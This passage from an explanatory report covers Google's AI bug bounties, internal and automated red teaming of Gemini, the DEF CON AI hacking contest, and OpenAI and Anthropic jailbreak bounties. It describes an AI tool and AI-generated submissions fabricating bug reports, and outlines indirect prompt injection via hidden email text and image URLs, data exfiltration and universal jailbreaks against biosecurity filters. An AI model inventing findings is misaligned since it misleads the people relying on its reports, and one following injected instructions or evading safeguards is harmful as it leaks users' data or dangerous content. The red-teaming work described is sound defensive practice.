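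The apparent sixteenfold rise in AI rewards, from $55,000 to $890,000, is unreliable because the first figure excludes a live event and the second very likely includes at least one. It is safer to compare programmes within 2025. Google paid hunters $17.1 million that year, about 5% of it for AI bugs. That was less than a quarter of what it paid for Chrome bugs, but more than the $482,000 SecurityWeek gives for all other kinds of abuse combined.

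### Changes around the AI VRP in 2026

Google doesn't appear to have changed the AI VRP's rules or rewards in 2026, although it changed several of its other bug bounties. In the spring it raised the top Android reward to $1.5 million and cut Chrome rewards. *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs* (Paganini, 2026) describes this as a shift towards severe bugs that AI tools are less likely to find.

The pause in the open-source bounty could affect the AI VRP more directly. Google tightened that bounty's rules in March, after a surge of AI-generated reports. According to *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports* (Keverenge, 2026), some of these reports gave detailed instructions for triggering bugs that didn't exist, while others described real coding mistakes in places no attacker could reach. The stricter rules evidently weren't enough to avoid the pause, which began on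 1 October. Google still accepts reports about the supply chain (the process of building and delivering code) and has promised an update in early 2027.

In the meantime, Poireault reports, Google has encouraged hunters to try its other bounties. It already sends open-source flaws closely tied to its AI products to the AI VRP, so some of the flood of reports may end up there. The AI VRP requires hunters to verify a bug themselves and explain the threat in plain language. An AI tool can write the explanation in seconds, so the requirement will help only if Google can easily tell whether the hunter verified the bug.

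## What bug bounties add to AI red teaming

Besides inviting bounty hunters to attack its AI systems, Google has an internal AI Red Team and software that attacks Gemini automatically. It also entered a model in a public hacking contest at DEF CON in August 2023.

| | bugSWAT | AI Red Team | Automated attacks on Gemini | DEF CON contest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who attacks** | invited outside hunters | Google staff | a program | 2,244 conference visitors |
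| **Access** | live products, engineers to ask, sometimes source code | inside access | the model, in a simulated task | one model for 50 minutes |
| **Success** | a new flaw that Google considers harmful | reaching a goal that a real attacker might have | the model leaks private data | completing one of 21 challenges |
| **Published** | report counts, totals and hunters' own write-ups | kinds of attack and general lessons | methods and success rates | totals; organizers shared the data with the US government |

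The AI Red Team imitates real attackers, from lone criminals to governments. Its July 2023 report, *Why Red Teams Play a Central Role in Helping Organizations Secure AI Systems*, lists six kinds of attack, and Google drew on it for the bounty rules it published that October. In one example, an email service uses a language model to detect phishing, and the attacker adds invisible text telling the model that the email is legitimate. Google's staff had therefore published a description of indirect prompt injection two months before outsiders used it against Bard's new extensions.

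A security team can know about a kind of attack without knowing every place where it works. To steal an email through Bard, Carta and Gardner had to combine an image address, a gap in a list of permitted sites and a forwarding service on Google's own website. An internal team might have found the same combination, but it has to cover a whole company's AI, while bugSWAT had several skilled people working on one feature as soon as it came out.

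Automated attacks test a narrower problem than bug hunters do, but much more thoroughly. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, a 2025 paper, describes the system used by Google's AI research lab. In the test, the user's conversation with Gemini contains a private detail, such as a passport number, and Gemini has to process an email written by an attacker. The attack succeeds if Gemini sends the detail to the attacker. A program writes the email's hidden instructions and repeatedly revises them based on Gemini's responses. Google can repeat this for each new version of Gemini, which would be tedious for a hunter. The paper reports that some defences that stopped a fixed set of attacks failed against attacks that adapted, and that more capable models weren't necessarily safer.

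But a test like this detects only the kinds of leak its designers thought of. If it checks only for emails to the attacker, it will miss a passport number leaked through an image URL. Outsiders can find leaks missing from the test, and automated testing can then build on what they find, as it did with the calendar attack.

### The other Las Vegas event

The DEF CON contest was very different from bugSWAT, though both took place in Las Vegas in August 2023 and involved Google. Crouse (2023) reports in *DEF CON Generative AI Hacking Challenge Explored Cutting Edge of Security Vulnerabilities* that each participant got 50 minutes with a randomly chosen model from one of eight companies. The challenges included getting a model to reveal credit card details, explain how to stalk someone, fail at maths and make up a landmark.

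The participants sent 164,208 messages in 17,469 conversations. Their 2,244 slots of 50 minutes add up to about 1,870 hours, or some 230 hours per company. The average participant had time for only eight short conversations, and nobody could spend weeks on one product, as Thacker did before Google's day at the Venetian.

Google would have paid nothing for much of what counted as success at DEF CON, because errors such as a made-up landmark have no victim. The contest also ran on a separate testing system built by Scale AI, so participants couldn't have found the missing ownership check that exposed pictures in Bard. But it could show better than bugSWAT how a large and mixed crowd gets models to misbehave. The organizers shared the results with the White House's science office and the Congressional AI Caucus.

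### Should a bounty pay for jailbreaks?

SecurityWeek quotes Google as saying that it doesn't consider a bounty "the right format for addressing content-related issues." According to TechRadar, Parsons and Bennett want people to report jailbreaks and alignment problems (cases where a model doesn't behave as its developers intended) through each product's feedback function instead.

The argument depends on how engineers fix the two kinds of problem. When a server fails to check who owns a picture, one report is enough for an engineer to add the check, and Google pays the person who reported it. If Google blocks the text of a jailbreak, people can reword it in thousands of ways. To train the model against jailbreaks in general, Google's safety teams need to follow trends across many reports, because they learn little from a single prompt. Google would also have to decide whether to pay for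 a reworded jailbreak as a new bug. The DEF CON contest, which gives some idea of the possible volume, produced 17,469 conversations in a weekend, while the 2023 bugSWAT produced 35 reports in a summer.

OpenAI and Anthropic have paid for jailbreaks anyway, by defining the goal precisely enough to leave little room for dispute. In July 2025, OpenAI (2025) offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak of ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that carries out tasks for the user. A single prompt in a fresh chat had to get answers to ten questions about biological and chemical dangers. The first team to get all ten answers with several prompts would win $10,000.

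In April, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) kept the $25,000 reward but had only five questions, and the prompt also had to avoid triggering moderation. In July, OpenAI (2026) doubled the reward to $50,000 and made the bounty a permanent private programme for GPT-5.6 and later models.

It is hard to judge how well this has worked. OpenAI's terms list the prizes but no winners, and participants must sign a non-disclosure agreement, according to ThreatCluster's *OpenAI Doubles Biosecurity Bug Bounty to $50K Amid AI Safety Concerns* (2026). OpenAI may have raised the reward because universal jailbreaks had become harder to find, or just because it wanted more skilled people to try.

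Anthropic has published more detail than Google, which gives no count of the hours participants spent at its events. *Constitutional Classifiers*, a 2025 paper by Anthropic researchers, describes filters that check the inputs and outputs of the company's model Claude. In a 2024 bounty, 183 people spent over 3,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get full answers to ten forbidden questions. The top reward was $15,000. Nobody succeeded, though that version of the filters also blocked too many harmless requests. Anthropic then opened an improved version to the public for a week in February 2025. Four participants got past all eight questions in that test, one of them with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid out $55,000. It offered up to $25,000 in another bounty that May.

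Both companies' prizes are largely for testing safeguards around the model. Engineers can adjust these safeguards without retraining the model, so Google's point about long-term training applies less here.

A model that explains how to make a biological weapon endangers people other than the user, so Google's usual reason for not paying, that bad output in a user's own session harms nobody else, doesn't apply here either.

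Google is probably right about ordinary jailbreaks, and the OpenAI and Anthropic bounties don't pay for them. But Google's argument doesn't explain why the AI VRP has no prize for a universal jailbreak on a few very dangerous topics.

A jailbreak that works on Gemini may well work on ChatGPT and Claude, but Gemini's feedback button sends the report only to Google. In the 2025 paper *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, Shayne Longpre and colleagues propose a standard form for outsiders to report AI flaws and a shared channel that passes each report to every company the flaw affects. They also want companies to promise not to take legal action against people who test AI systems in good faith.

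### Pay, discretion and secrecy

A hunter who finds a serious flaw could sell it instead of reporting it. Brokers who supply governments have publicly offered millions of dollars for ways to break into phones, far more than the AI VRP's maximum of $30,000. Google pays more where it faces competition from such brokers. It offers up to $1.5 million for breaking the security chip in its Pixel phones without any action by the owner, according to Help Net Security's *Google to pay up to $1.5 million for zero-click Pixel Titan M*.

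A flaw in Gemini is probably worth much less to a broker than a phone exploit, because Google runs Gemini on its own servers and can fix the flaw for everybody at once. A phone exploit keeps working on each phone until the owner installs an update.

Other bounties are probably the stronger competition for a hunter's time. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that OpenAI now pays up to $172,000, including bonuses, for exceptional findings in its ordinary security bounty. Google's own cloud bounty also competes with the AI VRP. It paid brutecat $30,000, the AI VRP's maximum, for each of two flaws in AI products. One flaw let an outsider rewrite the instructions of an online shop's AI search assistant. The other exposed users' chats with Vertex Assistant, an experimental helper for choosing AI models, because the server didn't check who was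 asking.

Google alone also decides what each report is worth. The panel's comments on several rewards, which brutecat published, show that this discretion can help hunters as well as hurt them. The panel reduced one reward to $18,000 because the damage depended on how the victim had set up a website. But it paid in full for the Vertex Assistant flaw, even though the product was unreleased and held no customer data, and added that it might not do so again. Someone else had already reported the shop assistant flaw, which would normally mean no reward, but the panel paid because brutecat's report revealed further damage. These comments all concern one very successful hunter's reports, and people whose reports Google rejected may see its discretion differently.

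Selection by invitation also has a drawback, since the same few dozen people may keep looking in the same places. An open contest can find talented people no company would have thought to invite, and one of the DEF CON winners was a student. But Google could hardly show source code to anyone who asked, and people without an invitation can still use the ordinary bounties. OpenAI has an even stronger reason to be selective, because a successful participant obtains dangerous answers about biology.

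The lack of published data is harder to defend. For each 2025 event, Google's yearly review gives little more than a number of reports and a sum of money. Readers can't tell how serious the flaws were or how many involved a language model. Secrecy makes sense while a flaw is open, but much less once Google has fixed it. Google lets hunters describe fixed bugs in detail, and outsiders know about the findings mainly because some hunters have done so. A yearly table of fixed flaws by type and severity would give the public far more information at little extra risk.

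### One hunter with an AI

brutecat's $500,000 in under three months is almost as much as the 38 hunters in Mexico City earned between them. He gave an AI model descriptions of Google's APIs and a tool for sending requests to them, and had it look for data that belonged to someone else.

At first, 90% of what the AI reported was junk. Some of it wasn't a security problem, and he had to rebuild each request by hand to find out whether the AI had made it up. He then required the AI to attach the record of a real request to every report, so that he could replay it with one click. He also spent more than a month refining his instructions, mostly to clarify what the AI should and shouldn't report. He writes that over half of the reports were accurate after that, although TechRepublic points out that he doesn't explain how he calculated this.

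Some of the flaws were in the Google Cloud console that Carta and Thacker had attacked in 2023, where Google still signed its queries. The AI found that a test version of the console seemed to let outsiders request a description of all the data and queries it offered. That isn't a security problem in itself, but the test version also skipped the signature check for requests from users who weren't logged in. This allowed brutecat and a collaborator, Michael Dalton, to map the interface and test it systematically.

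They found several queries that never checked whether the user was allowed to see the data. An attacker could take one of Google's own signed queries and put in the name of someone else's project, because the signature didn't cover that part.

None of this required much invention, and brutecat describes the AI's job as being "tireless about the obvious." Google can do the same to its own products, with the advantage of having all the source code. Keverenge reports that PageBreak, one of Google's AI agents, has found more than 500 flaws of a single type in the company's web apps. Google still expects to pay outsiders more in 2026 than in 2025, according to SecurityWeek. But if AI tools eliminate the obvious mistakes, hunters at live events will probably have to rely more on unusual ideas, such as hiding an email in an image URL.

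OpenAI is combining the two approaches. In November 2026 it announced that researchers from the security company Cathedral would work beside its own staff and use its models to attack its systems. This resembles bugSWAT, except that the outsiders come from a partner company instead of competing for rewards.

### The October 2026 pause

Many people who use AI to look for bugs evidently don't check the results as carefully as brutecat did. When Google paused part of its open-source bounty on 1 October, it said that the vast majority of the automated reports it received were invalid.

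The pause applies only to flaws in open-source products such as the programming language Go and Angular, a toolkit for building web apps, which is narrower than some headlines suggested. Markovic (2026) reports in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* that Google is still dealing with reports that arrived before October, and may accept reports of some flaws in open-source cloud software through the cloud bounty. The AI VRP, a separate programme, stayed open, and bugSWAT continued with the Singapore event that same month.

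Other companies have had the same trouble. Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports* describes firms suspending their bounties. In July, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports* (Hale, 2026) reported that GitHub had split its bounty into a public and a private scheme.

The invitation list should keep most junk reports out of live events, but it doesn't reduce the work that valid reports create. Keverenge cites a warning from GrapheneOS, which makes a security-focused version of Android, that Google is "completely overwhelmed" by flaws that AI has found inside and outside the company, and that this is affecting Android security fixes. If forty good hunters each brought a system like brutecat's to an event, Google could receive reports of more real bugs than its engineers could fix quickly.

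Live events can't replace the open bounties either, because newcomers need somewhere to prove themselves before Google has a reason to invite them. The October pause closed one such place.
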